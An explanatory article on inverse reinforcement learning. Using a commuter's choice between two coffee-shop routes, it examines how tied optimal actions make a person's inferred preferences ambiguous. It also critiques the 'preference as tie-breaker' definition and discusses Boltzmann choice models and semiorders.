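# Reward ambiguity and tied preferences when inferring human reward from demonstrations

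## Background: rewards, choices and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or acts according to how good they are. The hope is that a machine could watch a person drive, cook or walk to work and infer the reward function behind the person's choices. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) use the term for both the problem and the methods developed to solve it. All these methods face the difficulty that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. This difficulty is worst at a tie, when two options are equally good by the measure of the task, because the person's choice between them may express a taste, a habit or nothing at all.

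### Sequential decisions

IRL reverses the older problem of reinforcement learning, which is to find good behaviour given a reward. Nearly all work on IRL uses the vocabulary that Sutton and Barto (2018) set out in the *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a decision-maker called the agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which describes the situation, and picks an available action $a$. The next state is $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects the future.

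The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty cans and has two states, high battery and low battery. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. If it searches, it keeps running with some probability and otherwise gets stranded and has to be rescued. Each can gives a reward of 1, and each rescue gives a reward of -3. The same scheme applies to very different decisions. An action can be setting a motor's voltage or deciding to go to graduate school, and a state can include private experiences, such as having just been surprised.

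Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. They say a chess program should be rewarded for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture pieces and lose the game. A reward that depends only on winning does not distinguish between two strategies that are equally likely to win.

Agents care about more than the next reward, so the theory adds rewards up. The return from time $t$ onwards is

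$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. For tasks that come to a definite end, such as a game or a walk to the office, $\gamma$ can be 1 and the return is a plain sum.

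A policy is a rule for behaving: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. Once a policy $\pi$ is fixed, every action in every state has a value, the expected return from taking that action now and following $\pi$ afterwards. This is the action value or Q-value, $q_\pi(s,a)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. The Q-values under optimal behaviour, written $q_*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

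$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S_{t+1}, a') \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knows $q_*$ needs no further planning because it can choose the action with the highest value.

### Several optimal policies at once

Every finite MDP has exactly one optimal action-value function $q_*$, but it can have many optimal policies, because two actions in the same state can tie for the highest value. Any policy that puts all its probability on actions with the highest value in each state is optimal.

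A small grid in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a five-by-five board, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of $-1$. Leaving a special cell in the top row, second from the left, gives a reward of 10, leaving another special cell gives 5, and all other moves give 0. Under optimal behaviour, the cells north and east of the bottom-left corner both have a value of 16.0, so going either way from the corner is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 16.0 = 14.4$. In the corner, it is therefore optimal to always go north, always go east, or choose between the two at random with any probabilities.

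This is an exact tie, meaning that the two options have the same expected return under a stated reward. The tie depends on that reward. Adding a reward of 0.1 for going north from the corner breaks it, although the board looks the same. Suboptimal actions can also tie. From the same corner, south and west both run into the edge, and each is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 14.4$, or about 12.0. Someone watching an optimal agent will never see it choose between these two actions, because it takes neither.

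### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) raised the idea of working backwards from behaviour to reward in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Later work builds on the statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP.

Some notation from Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the question exact. Call an MDP without its reward an environment, $E$. Let $\mathrm{OPT}(E, R)$ be the set of all policies that are optimal in $E$ when the reward is $R$. The observer knows $E$ and sees a policy $\pi$, and has to find an $R$ such that

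$$\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(E, R).$$

The symbol in the middle means "is a member of", so the observed policy must be one of the optimal policies, but there may be any number of others. In the grid, an agent that always goes north from the corner satisfies this condition under the reward just described, and so does the agent that tosses a coin.

Observers rarely see a whole policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state, including states the person never enters. They usually have demonstrations instead, which are recorded sequences of situations and the person's actions in them. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for a fully known policy and a third for a finite set of recorded trajectories. They also gave the name "degeneracy" to the fact that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal.

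One reason to infer rewards from demonstrations is that good rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where people balance several aims at once but few could write down exactly how much of one they would give up for another. Jordan Alexander, in the 2018 Gradient explainer *Learning from humans*, imagines a programmer who has to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Parr (2024), in the Brown University lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what a person is optimising while riding a bicycle. Most people can demonstrate the ride but would struggle to answer. Parr adds that the case for inferring rewards from behaviour is less obvious in finance, where costs and rewards are grounded in real things.

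Copying the behaviour would also avoid the difficulty of writing a reward. The reason to infer the reward instead is that it carries over to new situations. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone builds a wall across the grid, a machine that has memorised "go north from here" walks into it, while one that has learned where the 10 is can plan a way round.

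That argument is sound if the machine has learned the right reward. But two rewards can imply the same best behaviour in the old grid and different best behaviour once the wall is up. Ambiguity that did no harm during the demonstrations can therefore do harm in the changed grid, where the learned reward was supposed to be useful.

How much this matters depends on the observer's goal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), distinguish two motives. In apprenticeship learning, the machine only has to perform the task well, so a wrong reward is acceptable if it leads to good performance. In preference elicitation, the goal is to learn the reward itself, so the inferred reward has to be correct. Amin and Singh have the second motive in mind when they describe a psychologist who studies what drives a mouse, or a marketer who wants to know how much a website's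 visitor values various offers.

### Two models of how rewards produce choices

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assuming a rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, called the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses three standard models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximal causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are enough to show why tied preferences matter.

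Ng and Russell's statement of the problem uses the optimality model, or exact maximisation, in which the person always picks an option with the highest value. If $c^*$ is the chosen option, $C$ the set of options and $V$ their value, then $V(c^*) \geq V(c)$ for every $c$ in $C$. Each choice thus gives a set of inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Tied options also satisfy them, and the model does not specify the probability of choosing each one, so any split is allowed. Options that are even slightly worse have a probability of zero, so one careless turn by a driver rules out the driver's real reward. People do make careless turns, and in hard problems they could not maximise exactly even if they tried. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the Bellman equation for backgammon, which has roughly $10^{20}$ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

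Boltzmann-rational choice makes room for mistakes. The person can pick any option, and the probability of picking it grows with the exponential of its value times a constant $\beta$:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta V(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta V(c')}}$$

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Suppose one of two options is better by 1. The person picks it about 73 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 95 per cent with $\beta = 3$, and half the time with $\beta = 0$. Under this model, large losses are rarer than small ones. At $\beta = 1$, the person picks an option that is worse by 2 about 12 per cent of the time. In decisions with several steps, the Q-value of an action can replace $V$.

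The formula is popular in psychology, economics and AI, but Jeon and colleagues give a better reason to accept it than its popularity. If we assume only that a person is content to come within some margin of the best reward on average, the most random distribution of choices consistent with that assumption is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin means a smaller $\beta$. This makes the model a sensible default for an observer who knows little, but it does not establish that people's mistakes actually follow this distribution.

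As $\beta$ grows without limit, Boltzmann-rational choice approaches exact maximisation, but the two models treat ties differently. When two options have equal value, their exponentials are equal, so the Boltzmann formula gives them the same probability for any $\beta$. A person who chooses between them a hundred times should therefore take each about fifty times. Exact maximisation equally allows the person to take the same option every time.

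Both models also need the set of options $C$. This set is known when a person is asked to compare two things, but a demonstration does not specify it. The usual assumption is that the person chose from everything they could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses this set wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

### A commuter and two coffee shops

A commuter walks to work every morning and buys a coffee on the way. Route A passes a loud coffee shop and route B passes a quiet one. Arriving at work with coffee gives a reward of 20, and each minute of walking reduces the reward by 1. Route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes $10 + d$ minutes, where an observer can read $d$ off a map. The only decision that matters is the choice of route at the front door, and the walk is short enough to leave out discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

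| Route | Shop | Minutes | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loud | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| B | quiet | 10 + d | 20 − (10 + d) = 10 − d |

The returns in the table come from the task reward, the reward used to score the task, which depends on coffee and minutes but not on noise. The commuter may well care about noise. Let $w$ be the value of the quiet shop to the commuter, measured in minutes of walking. A commuter with $w = 3$ would walk up to three extra minutes for quiet, one with $w = 0$ does not care, and one with a negative $w$ prefers bustle. Since each minute lowers the reward by 1, quiet adds $w$ to the value of route B. For the commuter, route B is therefore worth $10 - d + w$ and route A is worth 10.

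The observer knows the routes, the penalty per minute and the reward for the coffee, and sees which route the commuter takes, but does not know $w$. When $d = 3$, the task returns are 10 for A and 7 for B. When $d = 0$, both are 10, so the routes tie under the task reward.

One morning $d = 0$, and the commuter takes route B. What has the observer learned?

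## Saying which reward is meant: true, learned or conceptual

The observer has learned nothing about the task reward, because the map already showed that both routes return 10. The observer may have learned that the commuter likes quiet, provided the choice was not random or a habit. That liking could be part of the commuter's reward, or something separate that matters only when the routes have equal reward. Researchers use "preference" in both senses, and they also disagree about which reward to call the true one.

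### A preference as a tie-breaker

The narrower usage comes from Bradley Hayes's group at the University of Colorado. *Breaking the Tie* (Tripathi, 2023), a master's thesis that Hayes supervised, calls a preference a tie-breaker, an underlying factor that makes the person's reward function differ from the agent's. *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning* (Tripathi, Cao and Hayes, undated poster) offers the definition as a way to separate what a person prefers from what the task requires.

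Tripathi credits the idea to a note by Cao and Hayes, *"Preference in IRL" - what does it mean?*, listed without a venue or date. Web searches for its title and authors turn up no public copy. Tripathi's research page lists no later paper on the idea, so the account relies on a thesis and a poster. Neither contains a proof, and some terms become clear only when one works through a few cases.

The commuter example also comes from the thesis. Tripathi starts with routes of equal length, where the wish for a calm morning breaks the tie in favor of shop B, and then makes route B longer. If the commuter still goes to B, Tripathi concludes that they perceive the two options as equivalent but still prefer B. If B is a very long detour, the choice may no longer be reasonable, and much of the thesis is about where to set that threshold.

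Tripathi infers the perceived tie from the choice of B rather than observing it, and then needs the tie to count that choice as a preference. But a commuter who notices the extra minute and gladly accepts it for some quiet would also choose B.

### Three rewards for one walk

As before, the task reward counts coffee and minutes but not noise. Tripathi calls it the "ground truth reward", and the poster calls it the "true reward".

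The conceptual reward is the task reward as the person understands it. Tripathi and colleagues write $R_{\text{Human}}$ for the person's interpretation of the reward, and their example is someone who sees no practical difference between receiving \$1,000,000 and receiving \$1,000,001. A commuter might likewise ignore a one-minute difference. At $d = 1$ the task reward puts route B one point behind, but in this commuter's conceptual reward both routes are worth 10. The conceptual reward still depends only on coffee and minutes. A commuter who counts every minute therefore has a conceptual reward identical to the task reward, whatever they think of loud music.

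The learned reward, $\hat{R}$, is what an algorithm infers from the demonstrations. Suppose the task reward is given and the algorithm only has to estimate the value of quiet, $\hat{w}$. In the demonstration, the commuter takes route B at $d = 1$. If the commuter maximises reward exactly, B must be at least as good as A, so $9 + \hat{w} \geq 10$ and $\hat{w} \geq 1$. The algorithm might then estimate $\hat{w} = 3$.

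| Reward at $d = 1$ | Route A (loud) | Route B (quiet) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 9 | A |
| Conceptual reward of a commuter who ignores one minute | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Learned reward with $\hat{w} = 3$ | 10 | 12 | B |

The thesis and the poster do not keep these kinds of reward apart. Tripathi and colleagues define $R_{\text{Human}}$ as the person's interpretation of the reward, but they also derive it from the person's behaviour, which would make it a learned reward. Tripathi uses $\hat{R}$ both for the internal reward that the demonstrator is optimising and for the reward that IRL recovers. These are the same only if the recovery is perfect. In the table, the algorithm infers that the commuter has a preference for quiet worth three minutes, when in fact the commuter overlooked a minute.

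The phrase "true reward" causes worse confusion. In much other work on IRL, the true reward is the person's own hidden reward, including their tastes. For a commuter who values quiet at $w = 3$, that reward makes route B worth 12 at $d = 1$ and route A worth 10. Two engineers who agree to maximise the true reward could therefore choose different routes for this commuter if they mean different things by the phrase.

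*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) repeats a distinction between using reward to define a task and using it to provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. If a designer adds 0.1 for passing a signpost on route A, purely to speed up learning, then at $d = 0$ route A returns 10.1 and route B returns 10, so the routes are no longer tied. The tie-breaker account would now treat a commuter's choice of B as a mistake instead of a preference, although nothing about the walk has changed. The account therefore works only with a reward that only defines the task.

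### When a preference can exist

Tripathi and colleagues say in the poster that a preference can exist only where several options have equal expected reward, or where the person regards them as equivalent. Otherwise, the reward prescribes the best option, and choosing a worse one is incorrect. The thesis instead requires that the learned reward differ from the task reward ($R \neq \hat{R}$) for a preference to exist.

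A reward that differs from the task reward does not by itself show that the person has a taste. If we double the task reward, route A returns 20 and route B returns $20 - 2d$, but an exact maximiser takes the same route as before for every value of $d$. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, several reward functions are typically compatible with one policy, so an algorithm can easily return a reward that differs from the task reward when the person has no tastes. The problem remains if the commuter is Boltzmann-rational. Doubling the reward then does affect behaviour (with $\beta = 1$ and $d = 1$, the chance of taking A rises from 73 to 88 per cent), but doubling $\beta$ has exactly the same effect, so the commuter has become more consistent rather than acquired a taste.

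Tripathi presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so the stronger test is whether a preference can exist without a difference. Suppose $d = 0$ and the commuter takes route B on all twenty mornings. Under the Boltzmann model with the task reward, this has a probability of $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. The observer will reject the task reward as an explanation of the commuter's behaviour, so $\hat{R}$ will differ from $R$ and the condition is met.

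Under exact maximisation, however, always taking B is one of the optimal policies for the task reward, so an algorithm may return the task reward unchanged. If it does, then by Tripathi's condition a commuter who has chosen the quiet shop twenty times in a row has no preference. The task reward is consistent with these choices but doesn't explain them, because it gives no reason to take B over A. The explanation must be something else, such as a taste, a habit or the direction the front door faces.

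We can fix part of this by comparing optimal policies instead of reward values. In the notation from the background section, the requirement would be that $\mathrm{OPT}(E, \hat{R})$ and $\mathrm{OPT}(E, R)$ differ. Doubling the reward no longer meets the requirement, because it doesn't change the set of optimal policies. Adding $w = 3$ for quiet at $d = 0$ does meet it, because the task reward makes A, B and any mixture optimal, while the new reward makes only B optimal. Comparing optimal policies does not help an observer who sees only that the commuter always takes B, since that policy is optimal under both rewards.

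It also does not exclude mistakes. A commuter who misreads the map and takes the longer route will also end up with a learned reward that differs from the task reward. Tripathi rules this out by assuming that the person has complete knowledge of the environment and that any disparity between the two rewards is due solely to preference. These are strong assumptions, and they fit poorly with the rest of the account. Someone with complete knowledge knows that route B takes a minute longer, so they can decide that the minute does not matter, but they cannot overlook it.

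### Inside the reward, or after it

The tie-breaker account can be understood in two ways. On what might be called the difference reading, a preference is whatever separates the person's reward from the task reward. On the tie-only reading, a preference is not part of any reward and comes into play only after the rewards have produced a tie.

At $d = 0$, both readings lead to the same judgment of a commuter who takes B for the quiet. At $d = 1$, where the task returns are 10 for A and 9 for B, they lead to different judgments of the same choice.

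On the difference reading, an exact maximiser who takes B must have a $w$ of at least 1. A commuter with $w = 0.5$ also prefers quiet, but too weakly to take B over A at this distance.

On the tie-only reading, the commuter can prefer B only if 10 and 9 minutes count as equal. If the commuter did count the extra minute, choosing B was an error. Otherwise quiet decided the choice, which doesn't show how many minutes quiet is worth. Once the detour is long enough to count, the commuter goes back to A, however much they like quiet. A tie-only commuter who had overlooked the extra minute will also switch to A if they learn of it and count it, while a commuter with $w = 3$ who learns of it will still take B.

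Tripathi's thesis fits the difference reading better. Tripathi writes that if the person valued one path over another, this would show up in their reward function, which puts the taste inside the reward. The poster fits the other reading better because, besides its condition about ties, it requires that a choice that is suboptimal under the task reward be equivalent, in $R_{\text{Human}}$, to the optimal choice. Under this rule, if the commuter takes B at $d = 1$, $R_{\text{Human}}$ must add exactly 1 to route B, and if the commuter takes B at $d = 3$, it must add exactly 3. No fixed value of quiet satisfies both, so $R_{\text{Human}}$ can only record which differences the commuter disregards, and the liking for quiet must lie outside it.

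The two readings conflict. If the commuter's reward includes a taste for quiet worth 3, then at $d = 1$ route B is worth 12 and route A is worth 10. Neither the task reward nor the commuter's own reward then has a tie. By the poster's condition, someone who knowingly walks an extra minute for quiet has no preference for quiet. Most people would call that choice a clear case of preference, and this is the main drawback of the tie-only reading.

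The tie-only reading is related to a precise mathematical concept, the lexicographic order, which ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For the commuter, minutes would come first and quiet second. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method for learning such ordered lists of rewards from an expert's preferences, with examples inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplantation. An ordered list differs from a sum with a tiny $w$ because, for any $w$ above zero, some detour is shorter than $w$, and for that detour the sum favours B while the list favours A. But if the map gives only whole minutes, the list and a sum with $w = 0.5$ always recommend the same route, so we could not tell them apart from an exact maximiser's choices, however many we recorded.

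Real choices may fit neither reading. Cunningham and de Quidt, in *Implicit Preferences*, an economics discussion paper, describe a hiring manager who always picks a woman over a man with the same qualifications, but always picks the man when their qualifications differ. The manager seems to favour women at ties, but someone with a fixed preference for women should also pick the woman in some cases where qualifications differ, and this manager never does. Cunningham and de Quidt take such choices to reveal two layers of preference. An observer who inferred $w$ only from the manager's choices at ties would predict the other choices badly.

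### Preferences as rankings

Most IRL researchers use the word "preference" much more broadly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes IRL as inferring an agent's preferences from its actions, and notes that the field typically models them as a reward function. In this usage, any ranking of options is a preference, including the goal of the task. The commuter prefers coffee to no coffee, ten minutes of walking to thirteen, and quiet to noise. On the tie-breaker account, only the ranking of quiet over noise can be a preference.

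Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, also use "reward" to mean the whole reward function. They study an observer who watches someone still learning how to behave, such as a commuter who has just moved to town and does not yet know which route is shorter. They model the learner either as someone whose average shortfall against the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero, or as someone who converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. In each setting they prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward, or prove that no guarantee is possible. Such a learner's early choices differ from the best ones because of ignorance, but an observer who made Tripathi's assumption of complete knowledge would have to attribute the difference to preference.

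In a narrower version of the broad usage, a preference is an answer to a question. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, study how to learn a reward from people's preferences between pairs of trajectory segments (short stretches of behaviour), a type of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Knox (2025), in *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, separates the label a person gives from the hidden desires behind it. The algorithm assumes a rule for how desires produce labels and uses it to infer the desires from the labels. When the commuter looks at both routes and says "B", that answer is a label, the $w = 3$ behind it is a desire, and the Boltzmann formula could be the rule that links them.

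The broad usage suits an observer who wants to predict behaviour, or who has no independent statement of the task. It gives the algorithm a single reward to infer and accommodates trade-offs easily, so a commuter who gives up two minutes for quiet is no harder to describe than one who gives up none. But it doesn't separate the task from the person's way of doing it. If a robot learns from one cook that soup needs salt and that the spoons go on the left, it has no basis for deciding which of these to apply in the next cook's kitchen.

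The tie-breaker usage suits a designer who can say what counts as doing the task well and wants to follow users' preferences on everything else. But it requires knowing the task reward in advance. People often use IRL because nobody can write the reward down, as in Abbeel and Ng's example of driving, and then there is nothing to compare the learned reward with. Tripathi's experiments avoid this problem because they use simulated environments with known rewards.

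### One reward for the person, another for the robot

Suppose a robot fetches the coffee instead. The commuter would still take the quiet route if they made the trip themselves, but the music makes no difference to the robot. Should the robot take route B?

Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, offer a way to set up such cases. They distinguish the reward that drives the person's behaviour, $R_H$, from the reward that should direct the robot, $R_R$:

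$$R_H = R_H^{\text{goal}} + \lambda\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi_H, \qquad R_R = R_R^{\text{goal}} + \lambda\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \phi_R$$

Each reward has a goal part and a preference part. The features $\phi_H$ and $\phi_R$ describe aspects of the person's and the robot's actions that might matter to the person. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ determine how much each feature matters, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of preferences relative to the goal. (Candon and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\lambda$, but here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.) The robot knows the goal and the features and has to estimate the weights. Because both rewards share the same weights, the robot can learn how it should act by watching the person.

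For the commuter, $\mathbf{w}$ has one entry, the value of quiet. If the relevant feature is "the commuter has to listen to loud music", it is zero for any errand the robot runs alone. The preference part of $R_R$ is then also zero, and at $d = 1$ the robot should take route A, although the person it learned from always takes B. If an algorithm copied the commuter's reward to the robot unchanged, the robot would take B and waste a minute every morning.

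Candon and colleagues tested the idea on a pizza-making task in which a robot passes ingredients to a person, who assembles them. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot does not know what order the person wants them in, or how many ingredients the person will tolerate on the workspace at once. It learns from what the person does with the food and from the buttons the person presses to approve or disapprove of its actions. In simulations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when the robot used both sources, compared with 0.25 for button presses alone and 0.24 for actions alone.

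With 21 real participants and three pizzas each, the errors were much larger: 0.85 for the combination, 0.91 for actions and 1.01 for button presses. The overall effect of feedback type was not significant at the conventional level ($p = 0.07$), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. The participants had picked their preferences from a list, and the experimenter had checked that they understood them. The researchers could therefore compare their estimates with a known answer, which an observer at the commuter's front door does not have.

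The formula is a weighted sum, as on the difference reading, so a strong enough preference for quiet could in principle outweigh a longer walk. But Candon and colleagues also assume that the preference reward does not conflict with the goal reward. For example, the pizza has the same toppings whether the cheese or the sauce goes on first. Under this assumption, preferences apply where the goal leaves a choice open, much as Tripathi and colleagues require. The commuter example satisfies the assumption when $d = 0$ but violates it when $d = 1$.

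### When the person does not know the reward

Candon and colleagues build on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot work towards the same reward and only the person knows what it is. But people may not know their own reward, or may not have a complete one. They have partial models of the world that work well in familiar situations, with clear preferences within each model. A full reward would have to be put together from these pieces, and different ways of combining them could give different results.

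What a machine should do with a person's answer depends on whether it assumes that people know their own reward. Suppose it asks someone what they really want, and they say money and confirm that they are sure. If the machine assumes that people know their own reward, it has no reason to ask again and starts maximising money. If it assumes that "money" stands for a simplified picture that holds in ordinary life, it has a reason to ask about cases where that picture fails, such as whether they would want a fortune they could not spend if it made everyone despise them. Those questions may not produce a coherent reward either.

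The objection is strongest against work that treats the person's hidden reward as the true one. It matters for $w$, but less for the task reward, which a designer writes down, so nobody has to infer it from the commuter. The commuter's liking for quiet comes from ordinary mornings with a few other customers talking softly. One morning the quiet shop has no other customers, and the owner watches every sip. The commuter may never have considered whether this kind of quiet is worth three minutes, so an observer who assumes that $w = 3$ still holds is guessing.

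## Finding the ties a task leaves open

Because the designer writes the task reward down, an observer can work out where it leaves a choice open before watching anyone.

### Listing the ties

The procedure has three steps.

1. Solve the task under the task reward, which gives the optimal value $q_*(s,a)$ of every action in every state.
2. In each state, list the actions whose value equals the best value there.
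3. Choose a slack $\eta$, the amount of task reward that a single choice may give up, and list the actions within $\eta$ of the best.

In symbols, the third step lists

$$A_\eta(s) = \{a : \max_{a'} q_*(s,a') - q_*(s,a) \leq \eta\},$$

and setting $\eta = 0$ gives the exact ties of the second step. At the commuter's front door, the exact ties are routes A and B when $d = 0$. When $d = 1$ the list contains only A, but a slack of 1 brings B back.

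In the grid from the background section, an agent that starts in the bottom-left corner and heads for the cell worth 10 must go north four times and east once, in any order. North and east therefore tie in the lowest four cells of the left-hand column, and there are five equally good paths. Once the agent has gone east, the task reward determines every remaining move. An observer who wants to learn about the agent's tastes should look only at its moves in those four cells. But an agent that goes east immediately never reaches the other three, so its path gives no evidence about what it would have done there.

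The rule that an agent can combine exact ties however it likes can fail when $\gamma = 1$. If standing still had a reward of 0, waiting at the front door for a minute and then walking would be worth as much as walking at once. The list would then include waiting, and a commuter who chose it every time would never get to work. The example avoids this because each minute has a reward of $-1$.

The second step also needs a small tolerance in practice, because computed values contain errors. An algorithm that learns by trial and error might estimate route A's value at 10.02 and route B's at 9.97 when both are worth 10, and a test for equality would miss the tie. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the tolerance gradually shrinks to zero but does so faster than the errors shrink, the algorithm may keep treating one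 of two tied actions as worse. They recommend shrinking the tolerance very slowly.

Tripathi and colleagues observe that many tasks have no exact ties. A larger slack makes the list longer, but the added options may not interest anyone. In the corner of the grid, for example, moving north and moving east are each worth 14.4 and walking into the wall is worth about 12.0, so with a slack of 2.5, the list includes walking into the wall.

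### Waypoints and middle ranks

An intermediate preference can be about the steps toward an outcome or about outcomes ranked between the best and the worst. Demonstrations leave both kinds undetermined, for different reasons.

The coffee shops are waypoints on the way to the office. If the commuter takes route B at $d = 0$ and maximises exactly, then $w \geq 0$, so the quiet shop is at least as good to them as the loud one but need not be better. The commuter is also choosing between whole routes. If route B has a post box and fewer roads to cross, the choice shows only that B as a whole is at least as good as A. The commuter may dislike the quiet shop and put up with it for the post box.

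The morning has four possible outcomes. The best, $a$, is coffee with a free pastry, and the worst, $z$, is no coffee. Coffee from the loud shop, $b$, and coffee from the quiet one, $c$, fall in between, and the commuter values them equally. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes affect an exact maximiser's choices, so we can set the value of $a$ to 1 and the value of $z$ to 0. Then $b$ and $c$ share some value $u$ between 0 and 1. It could be 0.1, which means plain coffee is hardly better than none, or 0.9, which means the pastry adds little value.

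No choice between sure outcomes can tell these apart. The commuter picks $a$ over $b$, and $b$ over $z$, whether $u$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and would do so on a thousand mornings. Uncertain outcomes are different. Suppose a third shop gives a free pastry with every coffee but is closed on some mornings, and a commuter who finds it closed has no time to go elsewhere. If the shop is open with probability $p$, going there is worth

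$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

If a commuter takes a 70 per cent chance of $a$ over a sure $b$, then $u \leq 0.7$. If the same commuter refuses a 40 per cent chance, then $u \geq 0.4$, so $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The commuter's choice when offered a 55 per cent chance would halve that range. The commuter is indifferent when the probability equals $u$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this way of representing the strength of preferences to Ramsey in 1926, and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The resulting scale, like Celsius, has an arbitrary zero and unit, but comparisons between differences are meaningful.

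The value of $u$ matters to a robot that has to choose for the commuter under uncertainty. When the pastry shop is open on half of all mornings, the robot should go there if $u = 0.45$ and stay away if $u = 0.65$, and both values fit the choices above. The bounds also assume that the commuter always picks the option with the higher expected value. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 10$ and $u = 0.5$ would take the 70 per cent gamble about 88 per cent of the time but a 55 per cent gamble only about 62 per cent of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence when the gamble's probability is close to $u$.

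### Ties that people perceive

So far the ties have been equalities between numbers. A perceived tie is harder to describe with numbers.

Suppose a commuter notices a difference in walking time only if it is more than one minute, and can choose among routes of 10, 10.8 and 11.6 minutes. The 10-minute and 10.8-minute routes tie because they differ by only 0.8 minutes, and the 10.8-minute and 11.6-minute routes tie for the same reason. But the commuter notices the 1.6-minute difference between the 10-minute and 11.6-minute routes and prefers the shorter one, so their indifference is not transitive.

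*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gave a mathematical account of such preferences. A semiorder can arise when every option has an exact value and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. In Luce's example, also about coffee, someone who prefers one cube of sugar to five gets 401 cups, which go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Luce thought it evident that this person would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, although they prefer the first cup to the last.

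This is a problem for any conceptual reward that turns perceived ties into equalities, as Tripathi and colleagues' $R_{\text{Human}}$ does. It works for two routes but fails for three. If 10 minutes ties with 10.8, and 10.8 ties with 11.6, $R_{\text{Human}}$ has to give all three times the same number, but the commuter prefers 10 minutes to 11.6. Rounding down to whole minutes does not help, because it gives 10, 10 and 11, which keeps the first tie and loses the second. It is better to leave the exact minutes in the reward and put the threshold into the behavioural model.

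A tie-breaker makes the problem worse because it can make the commuter's choices circular. Suppose the 10.8-minute route is quieter than the 10-minute one, and the 11.6-minute route is quieter still. On the tie-only reading, the commuter chooses the quieter route whenever the times seem equal. They take 10.8 over 10 and 11.6 over 10.8 for the quiet, but 10 over 11.6 to save time. No reward function can reproduce these choices under exact maximisation, even one that rewards quiet, because each route in the cycle would need a higher reward than the one before it.

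If the commuter can choose from all three routes at once, the listing procedure still gives an answer. The 10-minute and 10.8-minute routes are within one minute of the best time, and the commuter takes the 10.8-minute route because it is quieter. But if roadworks close the 10-minute route, the best available time becomes 10.8 minutes. The 11.6-minute route is now within one minute of the best, and the commuter switches to it because it is quieter still, although neither route has changed. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks will mistake this for a change of taste.

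Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, dispute that people's perception really has this structure, because judgements about very similar things vary from one trial to the next. A person will sometimes call two cups different even when they contain the same amount of sugar. Researchers therefore have to compute a match from many judgements. A standard method is to find the amount of sugar at which people call the second cup sweeter half the time. Each cup then has exactly one match, and a chain of matching cups need not drift from one cube to five. Dzhafarov and Perry ran experiments in which people adjusted one stimulus until it appeared to match another, and found no evidence of drifting chains. They add that Luce later gave up the idea of a range of indistinguishable values.

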